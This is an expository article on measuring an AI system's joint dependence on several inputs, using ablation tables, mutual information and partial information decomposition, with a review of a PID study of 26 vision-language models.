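# Measuring whether an AI system's answer depends on several inputs together

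## What it means for an answer to need two sources together

Many AI systems answer from more than one input. A customer-service agent built on a language model may search a company's documents and query its database before it replies, and a medical model may receive a scan along with a written question. The reply may depend on the combination, so that neither input alone would have produced it. But one input might have been enough, or the model might have given the same reply from the question alone. Researchers have several ways of measuring which of these happened, and they disagree about what the number should count.

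Suppose a support agent must tell a customer whether a refund is allowed. A search of the shop's documents returns the policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A call to the order system shows that the parcel arrived 12 days ago. The agent can't determine whether the refund is allowed from either source alone.

A *source* is any separable input to the system; here the sources are the policy text and the order record. The *target* is the output whose dependence we want to measure. Here it is the agent's verdict, but it could also be a choice among options or an action such as paying out the money. *Parametric knowledge* is whatever the model can answer from its trained weights without any of the sources. For example, a model whose training data included thousands of returns pages can guess about refunds without either source. *Joint dependence* is the general term for an answer's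 need for several sources in combination, however it is measured.

Many tasks in agent benchmarks need two sources together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench tasks as pairing a database of customers and orders with rules the agent must follow, such as refund policies. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a simulated bank, where 698 documents contain the rules and tools show the state of the accounts. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card and the transaction history together require the agent to cancel it instead. The best agent that had to find the documents itself completed 25.5% of tasks on a single try. When the necessary documents were in the prompt, the best result was 39.7%, so finding them was clearly not the only difficulty. This doesn't prove that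 combining sources was the hard part, because an average task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, which leaves many other ways to fail.

### One answer under four conditions

The direct way to look for joint dependence is to run the agent with every combination of the two sources and record how often it gives the answer in question. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the agent receives | Probability of "refund allowed" |
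|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.50 |
| Policy only | 0.55 |
| Order record only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Suppose one tester compares only the top two rows. Adding the policy moves the probability by 0.05, so the policy looks almost useless. Another tester removes the policy from the full input, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, so the policy looks essential. Neither tester has made an error. The policy matters a great deal when the order record is present and hardly at all when it is missing, and no comparison that holds the order record fixed can show this difference.

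Each of these testers could have got the same reading from a table in which the two sources' separate gains add up to the whole gain of 0.45. If the policy alone had taken the agent to 0.85, removing it from the full input would still lose 0.35, but the separate gains would be 0.35 from the policy and 0.10 from the record. If the record alone had taken the agent to 0.90, adding the policy to an empty input would still gain 0.05, and the record alone would gain the other 0.40. In the actual table the separate gains sum to only 0.15, and all four rows are needed to calculate the shortfall.

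Evaluations often test too few combinations of sources to show whether an answer needs two of them together. *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about document pages, compares the full page with a page that shows only the evidence region, to test whether the region is sufficient, and with a page that hides only that region, to test whether it is necessary. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showing only the evidence raised the answer's average log-probability per token by 0.061, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 0.914 and made the answer less likely in 98.8% of examples. This is good evidence that the region matters, but the test treats the region as one block. If the block held two passages, the results could look the same whether the answer needed both passages or either one was enough.

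The row with neither source is the easiest for evaluators to leave out. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) shows why it matters with a small example. Two systems both score 0.60 with their documents, but without any evidence one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the documents added 0.50 to one score and 0.10 to the other. Xia's protocol also has four conditions: no evidence, the full long context, retrieved passages, and the annotated evidence by itself. It measures how much of the gain possible with the isolated evidence remains when the system is given a realistic input. A gain of 0.30 is three quarters of a possible 0.40 but three eighths of a possible 0.80. Because each condition supplies its evidence as a bundle, the protocol doesn't show whether the pieces inside it need one another.

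The wording of the question has to stay the same in every condition. Otherwise, a difference between the answers may come from the wording rather than the sources. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 language models statements that contradicted facts such as the capitals of countries. They found that phrasing alone could shift a model's reliance on its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points.

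### Four patterns behind the same accuracy

If the refund really is allowed, each system in the next table is right 95% of the time on its full input, so we cannot distinguish them by accuracy.

| Pattern | Neither | Policy only | Order record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources needed | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Either sufficient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
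| Neither used, answer already known | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Either source suffices if, for example, the policy promises a refund on this product at any time and the order record is marked "refundable". Each source adds its own part if the policy page mentions that the shop approves most requests and the record shows an unopened parcel. Each of these facts makes a refund more likely without depending on the other. The flat bottom row could come from a model that learned in training that this shop refunds everything.

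Flat or nearly flat rows occur in real evaluations. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They also described the missing images in detail, and the researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on a real image. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the larger models and the average radiologist on held-out questions. Some of that success came from patterns in how people had built the benchmark, so "already known" has to include what a model can guess from the question. Accuracy dropped markedly when the models were told that there was no image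 and asked to guess, so the wording of the prompt matters too.

A flat row shows that the answer did not *need* the sources, but the model may still have used them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results that 14 models received from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, the agents adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. They often did so on questions that they answered correctly without tools. On such a question, removing an uncorrupted tool would show no dependence, yet the tool's output could decide the answer if it differed from the model's own. To detect this, a tester has to change what the source contains.

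### Uncertainty in bits

The tables so far describe a single answer. Information theory works over a whole population of cases and asks how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a target Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The bit is the unit of entropy, which measures uncertainty. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) credits the word to J. W. Tukey. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, as does a refund verdict that could go either way with probability 0.50. A verdict that is "allowed" with probability 0.95 has about 0.29 bits.

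*Mutual information* is the average drop in entropy that comes from learning another variable X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, use a pair of linked coins, each of them fair when taken alone, that land the same way up 80% of the time. Before anyone looks, the first coin has 1 bit of entropy. After a look at the second coin, the odds on the first are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits.

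*Conditional mutual information* asks the same question of someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X₂;Y|X₁) = H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂).

In a version of the shop example, half the products have a 30-day refund window and half a 90-day one, while half the orders are 20 days old and half are 60 days old, independently of the product. A request fails only when the order is 60 days old and the window is 30 days, so three quarters of requests succeed and the verdict has 0.81 bits of entropy. The age of the order alone supplies 0.31 bits of information about the verdict, but it supplies 0.50 bits to someone who already knows the policy. The order record is therefore more informative with the policy than without it, as the four-condition table showed in a different unit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) starts from the chain rule,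 which states that the information from both sources equals the information from one plus the conditional information from the other (0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits).

Mutual information measured across many cases can be zero even for a source the agent needs. Suppose the shop had only the 30-day policy. The policy text would be identical in every case, so its entropy would be zero, and so would its mutual information with the verdict, even if the agent went badly wrong whenever the text was missing. This is because mutual information measures how much we learn about the target from variation in a source, while the four-condition table measures the effect of the source being present.

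The conditional quantity also helps explain why models learn to answer without using their images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible model that reads both the image V and the question Q with the best possible model that reads only the question. The usual training loss falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer A. Its lowest possible average is H(A|Q,V) for the model with the image and H(A|Q) for the model without it. The difference is I(A;V|Q), the information the image gives about the answer once the question is known. When the answers can be predicted from the questions alone, this difference is close to zero, and training puts almost no pressure on the model to use the image. Across the ten kinds of image that Ahmed and colleagues tested, having the image raised accuracy by between 0.012 and 0.773,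 though they caution that these figures do not estimate I(A;V|Q).

### Who asks, and three ways to answer

A developer usually starts from a wrong answer. If the refund agent stays at 0.60 whether it has both sources or the order record alone, then the policy reached the agent but changed nothing, and there is little point in improving the search. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) traces errors in a similar way for agents that operate a water chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Accuracy fell when long output went into files instead of straight into the prompt. The researchers reran all 11,007 simulator calls and found that the agents had computed the correct value about as often either way, but had answered with it less often when the output went into files.

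An auditor needs to know whether an answer depended on the evidence, since it may well be right even if it didn't. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines a benchmark whose reference answers merely describe the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai"). A judge with only this description to check against cannot tell whether the temperature in the reply came from the tool, or whether the agent called the tool at all.

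Asking a model where its answer came from does not settle which sources the answer depended on. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context or Knowledge* that a model can answer "Paris" from a document or from memory, and that a document may support an answer without having produced it. They had four models answer a question and then name the source of the answer. Changing the document between the answer and the report never altered the report in the main experiments. Swapping in the internal state stored from another run, with the same question and answer but a different document, altered the report every time. The report therefore depends on a trace of the earlier computation. It remains open whether that trace records that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was present, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are accurate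 in general.

In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ask more broadly which interactions between different kinds of input a task requires and, separately, which of them a given model captures. A task may require two sources while the model relies on a shortcut that uses only one, so measuring the dataset cannot replace measuring the system.

Three approaches try to measure joint dependence. Information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas recommend, divides the information the sources carry about the target into information they share, information that only one of them carries, and synergy, which is available only from the combination. Interaction scoring hides some of the sources, gives each remaining subset a value, and checks whether the combination has an effect beyond the sum of the single sources' effects. In *MaxShapley* (2025), for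 example, a language model can assign the value by grading from 0 to 1 how well a subset answers the query. The rerun approach changes what a source contains and runs the system again with the change in place. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), for example, alters a patient's record so that the change reaches the agent only through the chart sections it chooses to read.

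## The view that joint dependence is synergistic information

Information decomposition equates joint dependence with *synergy*, the information about the answer that is available only from the inputs together. Information that each input carries on its own is *redundancy*, and information that only one of them carries is *unique information*. Williams and Beer introduced this split, the *partial information decomposition* (PID), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate synergy and redundancy with a pair of letters. The reader needs both letters if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, but either is enough if both contain the same plain text.

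Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should base claims of synergy and emergence on PID. Researchers now use these words for interactions between parts of a network, the gain from running several agents, and the gain from pairing a person with a model. Each field measures something different, so nobody can compare the claims or settle disputes about them. Riedl and Rosas propose a single criterion, that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. An experiment can show that a system fails this test.

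Comparing performance doesn't provide the same test, because an agent can also do better with both sources when each merely adds its own part. PID measures combining and adding as separate terms, both in bits. Riedl and Rosas point out that researchers can show synergy is present without calculating every term, by bounding the other terms and finding that they can't account for all the information. Researchers still have to choose the sources and the target, because the theory doesn't specify them.

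### Three equations and four unknowns

Let X₁ and X₂ be the sources and Y the target. Write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique information in each source, and S for synergy. Then

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂.

Shannon's theory gives the three quantities on the left. But three equations cannot determine four unknowns, and the most we can get by combining them is a difference. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

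I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = S − R.

The left side is the *whole-minus-sum score*. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, also calls it net synergy.

The equations don't settle the amount of synergy in the shop example from the previous section, where a request failed only when the order was old and the refund window was short. Each source alone gives 0.311 bits about the verdict, and the two together give 0.811. If redundancy is zero, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information and synergy is 0.189. If redundancy is 0.311, neither source has any unique information and synergy is 0.5. Any redundancy between those two values also fits the equations. More data wouldn't help, because these figures already assume that we know every probability exactly.

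Williams and Beer required that any redundancy measure ignore the order of the sources, equal the mutual information with the target when there is only one source, and never increase when a source is added. These axioms are too weak to pick out one measure, and *On extractable shared information* (2017) describes the bounds they set as crude. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one of the four terms, and most start with redundancy.

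### Two definitions

The simplest choice is *minimum mutual information* (MMI), which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source amounts:

R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

Under MMI, the weaker source never has unique information, and synergy is the information the weaker source adds about the target once we know the stronger one. Barrett justified MMI for jointly Gaussian variables with a one-dimensional target. In that case, MMI matches every decomposition whose redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately varies with the target.

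Answers in text aren't Gaussian. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI may be inappropriate in more general settings, but note that it can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy. But S − R is fixed, so the largest possible redundancy comes with the largest possible synergy. MMI therefore gives the highest synergy that any decomposition without negative terms allows, which makes a test for synergy above zero easier to pass.

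Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from decisions instead. Suppose one person sees only the refund policy and another sees only the order record. Each chooses an action, and the reward depends on the action and the true verdict. The policy has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, its reader can expect to earn more than the reader of the record. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as requiring anyone who claims to have unique information to be able to prove it.

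Each reader's expected earnings depend only on how that reader's own source varies with the verdict. Neither reader sees the other source, so the way the two sources vary together, called their *coupling*, doesn't affect those earnings. Bertschinger and colleagues concluded that unique information should depend only on the two source-target pairs. Redundancy equals I(X₁;Y) − U₁, so it must also depend only on those pairs. The joint information does change with the coupling, so synergy, the only remaining term, must change with it.

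MMI has this property too, since it uses nothing but the two single-source amounts. Bertschinger and colleagues added a second requirement, that the pairs alone should never be enough to tell whether there is any synergy. Only one measure satisfies both:

S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − min I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y).

Here Q ranges over every joint distribution that preserves the relation between each source and the target but may couple the sources differently. The minimum is the least information the two sources could jointly provide about the target, given what each provides alone. Synergy is the information they actually provide beyond that minimum. Among continuous measures that depend only on the source-target pairs and have no negative terms, this one always gives the smallest synergy, while MMI gives the largest. Liang and colleagues adopted it for models that combine text, images and other kinds of input.

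### Three targets made from two fair bits

The two definitions agree on some targets and disagree on others. In each case below, the sources are independent fair bits.

| Target | Each source alone | Both sources | S − R | MMI | Bertschinger's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: do the bits differ? | 0 | 1 | +1 | S = 1 | S = 1 |
| AND: are both bits 1? | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 | R = 0.311, S = 0.5 | R = 0.311, S = 0.5 |
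| Copy: both bits, written out | 1 | 2 | 0 | R = 1, S = 1 | U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 |

In the XOR case, neither input bit alone gives any information about whether the two differ, so R + U₁ and R + U₂ are both zero. If no term can be negative, then R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, and the whole bit of information is synergy. We can work this out from the equations without defining redundancy.

The shop is an example of *AND*, with a refusal as the 1. MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information the sources give separately. Both give 0.311 bits, so redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Bertschinger's measure gives the same result by comparing the real shop with an imaginary one, where every 60-day-old order is for a product with a 30-day window and every 20-day-old order is for a product with a 90-day window. The imaginary shop refuses half of the 60-day-old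 orders. Each source predicts the verdict exactly as well as in the real shop, but the sources duplicate each other, so together they give only 0.311 bits, which is 0.5 bits less than in the real shop.

Independent sources can be redundant. Here the redundancy comes from the rule, not from any correlation between the sources. A recent order and a long window each guarantee a refund, so either fact alone excludes a refusal.

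In the copy example, the agent fills in a form with one field for the refund window and one for the age of the order. Each source gives 1 bit about the form, and together they give 2 bits. Under MMI, redundancy is 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Under Bertschinger's measure, each source has 1 unique bit and there is no synergy. A completed form shows exactly what both sources contained, so only the actual coupling is compatible with the pairs, and the minimum equals the actual joint information.

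Williams and Beer's own redundancy measure also gives 1 bit here. For each outcome of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about that outcome, then averages over outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy. According to Liardi and colleagues, the fault is that it compares how much information each source provides, regardless of whether they provide the same information. MMI has the same weakness.

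One can defend the 1-bit answer by replacing the four possible forms with the codes A, B, C and D, which changes no probability. The target then has no separate fields, and each source narrows four codes down to two, so it is no longer obvious that the sources have nothing in common. But someone testing an AI system usually knows that the answer has parts. A reply that quotes one fact from each of two documents is incomplete without both, yet no part of it comes from combining them. For a tester who wants to detect combination, MMI gives the wrong result here and Bertschinger's measure gives the right one.

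The copy case also affects one of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas recommend. The sources in that test are the present states of two agents, and the target is their joint future state. Two agents that never interact and each keep their own random bit would score 1 bit of synergy under MMI. The multi-agent study that Riedl and Rosas describe used a second redundancy measure, Williams and Beer's, as a check, but that measure has the same problem. The study also included a null model for autocorrelation, which is a more relevant safeguard.

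In a worked example from Williams and Beer, the three measures give different amounts of synergy. The target has three equally likely values, which we can call refund, exchange and refusal. One source shows only whether the outcome is an exchange, and the other shows only whether it is a refusal. Williams and Beer's measure gives ⅓ bit of synergy, MMI gives ⅔ bit, and Bertschinger's measure gives zero.

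Even when the definitions agree that there is synergy, the system may only be adding its inputs. Barrett considered two uncorrelated Gaussian sources that contribute linearly to the target. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the whole-minus-sum score is about 0.085 bits, so synergy is positive under any definition without negative terms. Barrett attributes this to the logarithm in Shannon's measure. If we measure information as a reduction in variance instead, the score is exactly zero.

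### Desirable axioms conflict

The obvious objection to PID is that nobody has found the right definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures, with no consensus among researchers. They also show that no measure can have all the properties researchers want, because some of those properties contradict one another.

One contradiction appears with three sources. Take two independent fair bits, and let a third source state whether they differ. The target is a record of all three. It contains only 2 bits of information, because any two sources determine the third. Now consider three plausible principles:

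- Independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies them.
- Relabelling the target changes nothing.
- No term is negative.

Any two of the sources are independent, and the record is a relabelled copy of those two. The first two principles therefore imply that no pair has any redundancy. Each source carries 1 bit, and since no other single source carries any of it, the three bits must be separate parts of the total. But the total is only 2 bits, so some other term must be negative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that the conflict arises for every number of sources from three up.

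Each measure has an unavoidable limitation. MMI violates the first principle, as the copy case showed. Bertschinger's measure satisfies all three principles for two sources, but Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that it cannot be extended to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without negative terms.

Another conflict arises with only two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule for the target, so we can add the information about one part of an answer to the information about the rest given that part, and get the total. Liardi and colleagues prove that redundancy cannot obey such a rule if it also satisfies Williams and Beer's three axioms. In the copied-bits example, suppose we begin with whether the two bits differ. Neither source alone gives any information about this, so redundancy is zero. Once we know whether they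 differ, each source determines the other, so they have 1 bit of redundancy about what remains. The total is 1 bit. Now suppose we begin with the value of the first bit. The second source gives no information about it, and once we know it, the first source adds no information about the second bit. The total is now zero. A tester who decomposes a long answer part by part therefore can't add up the redundancies, because the result depends on the order of the parts.

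*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues, more radically, that the problem is the assumption that information divides into separate parts that sum to the total. Other papers keep the framework and change the axioms. In *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), Kolchinsky gives five axioms that only one redundancy measure satisfies. The disagreement is then over the axioms rather than the measures. According to Liardi and colleagues, Kolchinsky's measure can lead to negative terms.

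Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best everywhere. They reply that researchers should choose one that suits the data and the problem, and that many of the definitions agree in practice. Liardi and colleagues offer some guidance on choosing. Researchers who want to interpret each term as an amount of information that someone could transmit or exploit should require non-negative terms. Those who expect independent sources to contribute separately to a composite target should reject measures that yield redundancy in the copy case. With noisy data and few samples, it helps if small changes in the probabilities change the result only slightly, as they do with both MMI and Bertschinger's measure. Some measures apply only to discrete variables and others only to Gaussian ones, which narrows the choice further.

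This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the original case for PID. Riedl and Rosas wanted a common standard so that researchers could compare claims of synergy. Two studies that use different definitions may report different amounts of synergy for the same system, and in the copy case one would report some and the other none. So a figure for synergy means little unless the researcher names the measure, preferably one chosen before seeing the results. A positive whole-minus-sum score is the evidence that depends least on this choice, because the score equals S − R, and S is at least that large if redundancy cannot be negative.

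### More than two sources

Three sources allow new kinds of term that aren't possible with only two, such as redundancy between one source and the synergy of two others. For example, suppose the refund agent also retrieves a colleague's note that states the verdict. The note alone supplies the same information as the policy and the order record together.

Williams and Beer assign one term to each collection of source groups in which no group contains another. For two sources there are four such collections: either source separately (redundancy), source 1 alone, source 2 alone, and the pair together (synergy). For three sources there are 18, and for four there are 166. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the count for n sources as D(n) − 2, where D(n) is the nth Dedekind number. This count grows faster than exponentially, and with eight sources it exceeds 5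 × 10²². Tasks in the simulated bank described earlier need 18.6 documents on average, so a full decomposition with each document as a source is not feasible.

A researcher can group the sources, calculate only the terms of interest, or decompose small subsets and combine the results. Alternatively, they can use a summary that needs only ordinary entropies and therefore no definition of redundancy.

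The **whole-minus-sum score** for n sources is the information they jointly give about the target minus the sum of what each gives alone. Even for two sources, a score of zero can mean either no synergy or synergy cancelled by equal redundancy. Williams and Beer constructed a case where, under their measure, both are half a bit. With more sources, redundancy also gets more weight than synergy. Suppose three sources all contain the same random bit A, and each also contains a private random bit. The target consists of A and the parity of the private bits, meaning whether their sum is odd. One of the target's 2 bits is fully redundant, and the other requires all three sources. But each source alone gives 1 bit, so the sum counts the redundant bit three times and the score is 2 − 3 = −1, which hides the synergy.

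**O-information.** This compares two measures of how strongly a set of variables depend on one another. If Z₁, …, Zₘ are the sources and the target together, and Z₋ᵢ is all of them except Zᵢ, then

Ω = [Σ H(Zᵢ) − H(Z)] − [H(Z) − Σ H(Zᵢ|Z₋ᵢ)].

A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. The formula treats the target like any other variable, which is a serious drawback for measuring joint dependence. If three retrieved passages repeat the same random bit and the agent answers by tossing a coin, Ω is +1 because of the redundancy among the passages, though none of it involves the answer.

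**Shannon observables.** Gutknecht and colleagues keep the target separate and use two averages. The *average degree of redundancy* is the number of single sources that can supply a typical piece of the information:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y).

The *average degree of vulnerability* is the number of sources whose individual removal would destroy it:

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y).

X stands for all the sources together and X₋ᵢ for all except Xᵢ. If three sources are identical copies of the target, r̄ is 3 and v̄ is 0. If the target is the parity of three random bits, r̄ is 0 and v̄ is 3. If a single source supplies all the information about the target, both averages are 1.

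For two sources, r̄ and v̄ always add up to 2, so the second average adds no information. In the shop example they are about 0.77 and 1.23. With three sources, one average no longer determines the other. Suppose any two of three passages are enough to work out an answer, but no single passage gives any information about it. The answer needs a combination of passages, but it can still be worked out after any one is removed, so both averages are zero. A tester who removed the passages one at a time would find no dependence on any of them. The averages still can't fully describe a mixture. In the example with the shared bit A, both equal 1.5, because half of the information is available from each of three sources alone, and the other half is lost if any one of the three is removed.

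The number of entropies needed to compute r̄ and v̄ grows only in proportion to the number of sources. These entropies can still be hard to estimate, because the joint information involves every source at once.

Readers also have to check the sign convention before comparing results, because papers define nearly the same difference with opposite signs. The conventions for two sources and a target are as follows.

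| Quantity | Used by | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum score | Barrett | Net synergy |
| Interaction information | Williams and Beer | Net synergy |
| Co-information | Bertschinger and colleagues | Net redundancy |
| Three-way mutual information | Liang and colleagues | Net redundancy |
| Redundancy–synergy index | Gutknecht and colleagues | Net redundancy |

The term "interaction information" is also ambiguous. Bertschinger and colleagues note that it was the original name for co-information, but Williams and Beer use it for the quantity with the opposite sign. With three sources, interaction information no longer separates synergy from redundancy under either sign convention. Williams and Beer calculated it for a target that is the parity of three random bits and for a target that all three sources copy, and got +1 bit both times.

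## What information decomposition has found in language and vision-language models

Vision-language models are a natural fit for PID because they take two clearly different kinds of source, an image and a text. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions about images: MMBench for general visual reasoning, POPE for whether an object is present, Reefknot for how two objects are related, and PMC-VQA for medical questions.

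The text source includes both the question and the answer options. The target is the option the model chooses, so the calculation never uses the correct answers. A model that becomes confidently wrong when it has both inputs can therefore get as high a synergy score as one that becomes confidently right.

### Three runs per question

Xiu and colleagues ran each model on the full input, on the image alone, and on the text alone. To remove an input, they replaced its embeddings (the vectors that represent it inside the model) with random noise. The noise had the same average and spread in each dimension as real embeddings of that kind, which kept the vectors on their usual scale. They then gave the three sets of predictions, an averaged image vector, and an averaged text vector to BATCH, a neural-network estimator that Liang and colleagues built for Bertschinger's measure.

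BATCH needs a target with a finite set of values, which multiple-choice options provide. If the answers had been open-ended, the researchers would have had to sort them into groups, and the synergy might have depended on how they did so.

Restricting the target to the listed options can mislead, because a language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary and may give those options very little of it. For example, if four options get 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which looks like a real preference. Xiu and colleagues therefore used an even split instead whenever the options' combined score fell below 0.3.

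PID also needs the overall distribution of answers across questions. The researchers estimated it by averaging the predicted probabilities of all the options, which gives a model with no preference 0.25 for each of four options. Counting only the top option for each question would have made such a model seem to choose A every time, because ties always resolve the same way.

### High synergy mostly means that the image mattered

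Synergy made up a large share of the information on MMBench and POPE. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, its share was markedly lower, more of the information was unique to the text, and accuracy was typically 20–30% lower. Xiu and colleagues call MMBench and POPE "synergy-driven" and the other two datasets "knowledge-driven", and they suggest that combining the inputs can't make up for knowledge the language model lacks. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar split, with high synergy on reasoning tasks and more reliance on text alone on expert tasks. But it takes its vision-language formulation from Xiu and colleagues, so the agreement isn't an independent check on the method.

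Redundancy and the image's unique information were small on most of the datasets, partly because of the question format. When noise replaces the text, the model has neither the question nor the meanings of A, B, C and D, so it can hardly use the image to pick a letter. Both terms must be small when the image alone provides almost no information.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), another PID study of vision-language models, states that the information the image adds once the text is known equals the image's unique information plus synergy. If the unique information is close to zero, synergy is almost everything the image adds. A question about the colour of a car could therefore score as much synergy as one that requires careful spatial reasoning. High synergy shows that the image influenced the model's choice once it had the question, but not that the model did anything difficult with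 the two together.

POPE was an exception, with substantial redundancy. Xiu and colleagues suggest that the image and the text can each confirm that a common object is present. That explanation is doubtful, because the model can't identify which object the question is about when the text is hidden.

The noise runs may also distort the terms. In one Reefknot example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image-only prediction was split evenly over the four options, showing no preference, yet the estimate gave the image 0.60 of unique information. This is probably because the calculation compares each prediction with the model's average prediction, which need not be even. In a true joint distribution, the image-only predictions would average out to the overall one, but predictions from runs with noise may not. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their terms describe the model under this probe and not under natural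 single inputs.

They also tested which quantities correlate with accuracy across the 26 models. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how the models rank on two measures. The last column reverses the sign of the published figures to match the convention used here.

| Dataset | Synergy | Unique to text | Total information | Whole-minus-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.632 | 0.757 |
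| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.157 | 0.701 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.348 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.587 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate. On the other two datasets, information unique to the text predicts accuracy better than it does on MMBench and POPE, as Xiu and colleagues note, but its correlation with accuracy is still slightly lower than synergy's. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level on Reefknot.

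The whole-minus-sum score does about as well as synergy on three datasets and better on PMC-VQA. We would expect this if the image alone gives little information, because redundancy is then close to zero and the score nearly equals synergy. The disagreement over how to define redundancy therefore matters little for this result, and ordinary mutual information could have produced much the same ranking.

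As a further check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The loss correlated with synergy at 0.809 on MMBench and 0.744 on POPE, but only 0.459 on Reefknot and 0.400 on PMC-VQA. These correlations support the view that the score reflects reliance on the image, but less strongly than they appear to, because the synergy estimate already compares a run with the image to one without it. Removing the image also can't show whether a model combined it with the text or used it on its own.

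The results hardly changed when the researchers pooled the embeddings in three different ways. Synergy on MMBench stayed at 1.112 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ranged from 0.630 to 0.637 for Cambrian-34B. Xiu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the embeddings barely affect the estimate, which comes almost entirely from the predictions in the three runs. Those runs correspond to three rows of the refund agent's four-condition table, and no run corresponds to the row in which the agent has neither source.

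### Differences between model families

Some model families, including InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, combined high synergy with less information unique to the text. Xiu and colleagues call these *fusion-centric*. The families they call *language-centric*, such as Gemma3 and Cambrian, showed the opposite pattern. Synergy was lower for every family on the knowledge-driven datasets, but the families kept similar relative positions on both kinds of dataset.

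The contrast is large for some pairs of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.112 for synergy on MMBench, while Gemma3-4B scored 0.167. On PMC-VQA, the information unique to the text was 0.665 for the Qwen model and 1.864 for Gemma. But the grouping is based on family medians, and individual models don't always fit it. Cambrian-34B, from a language-centric family, scored 0.698 for text-unique information on PMC-VQA, lower than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.893.

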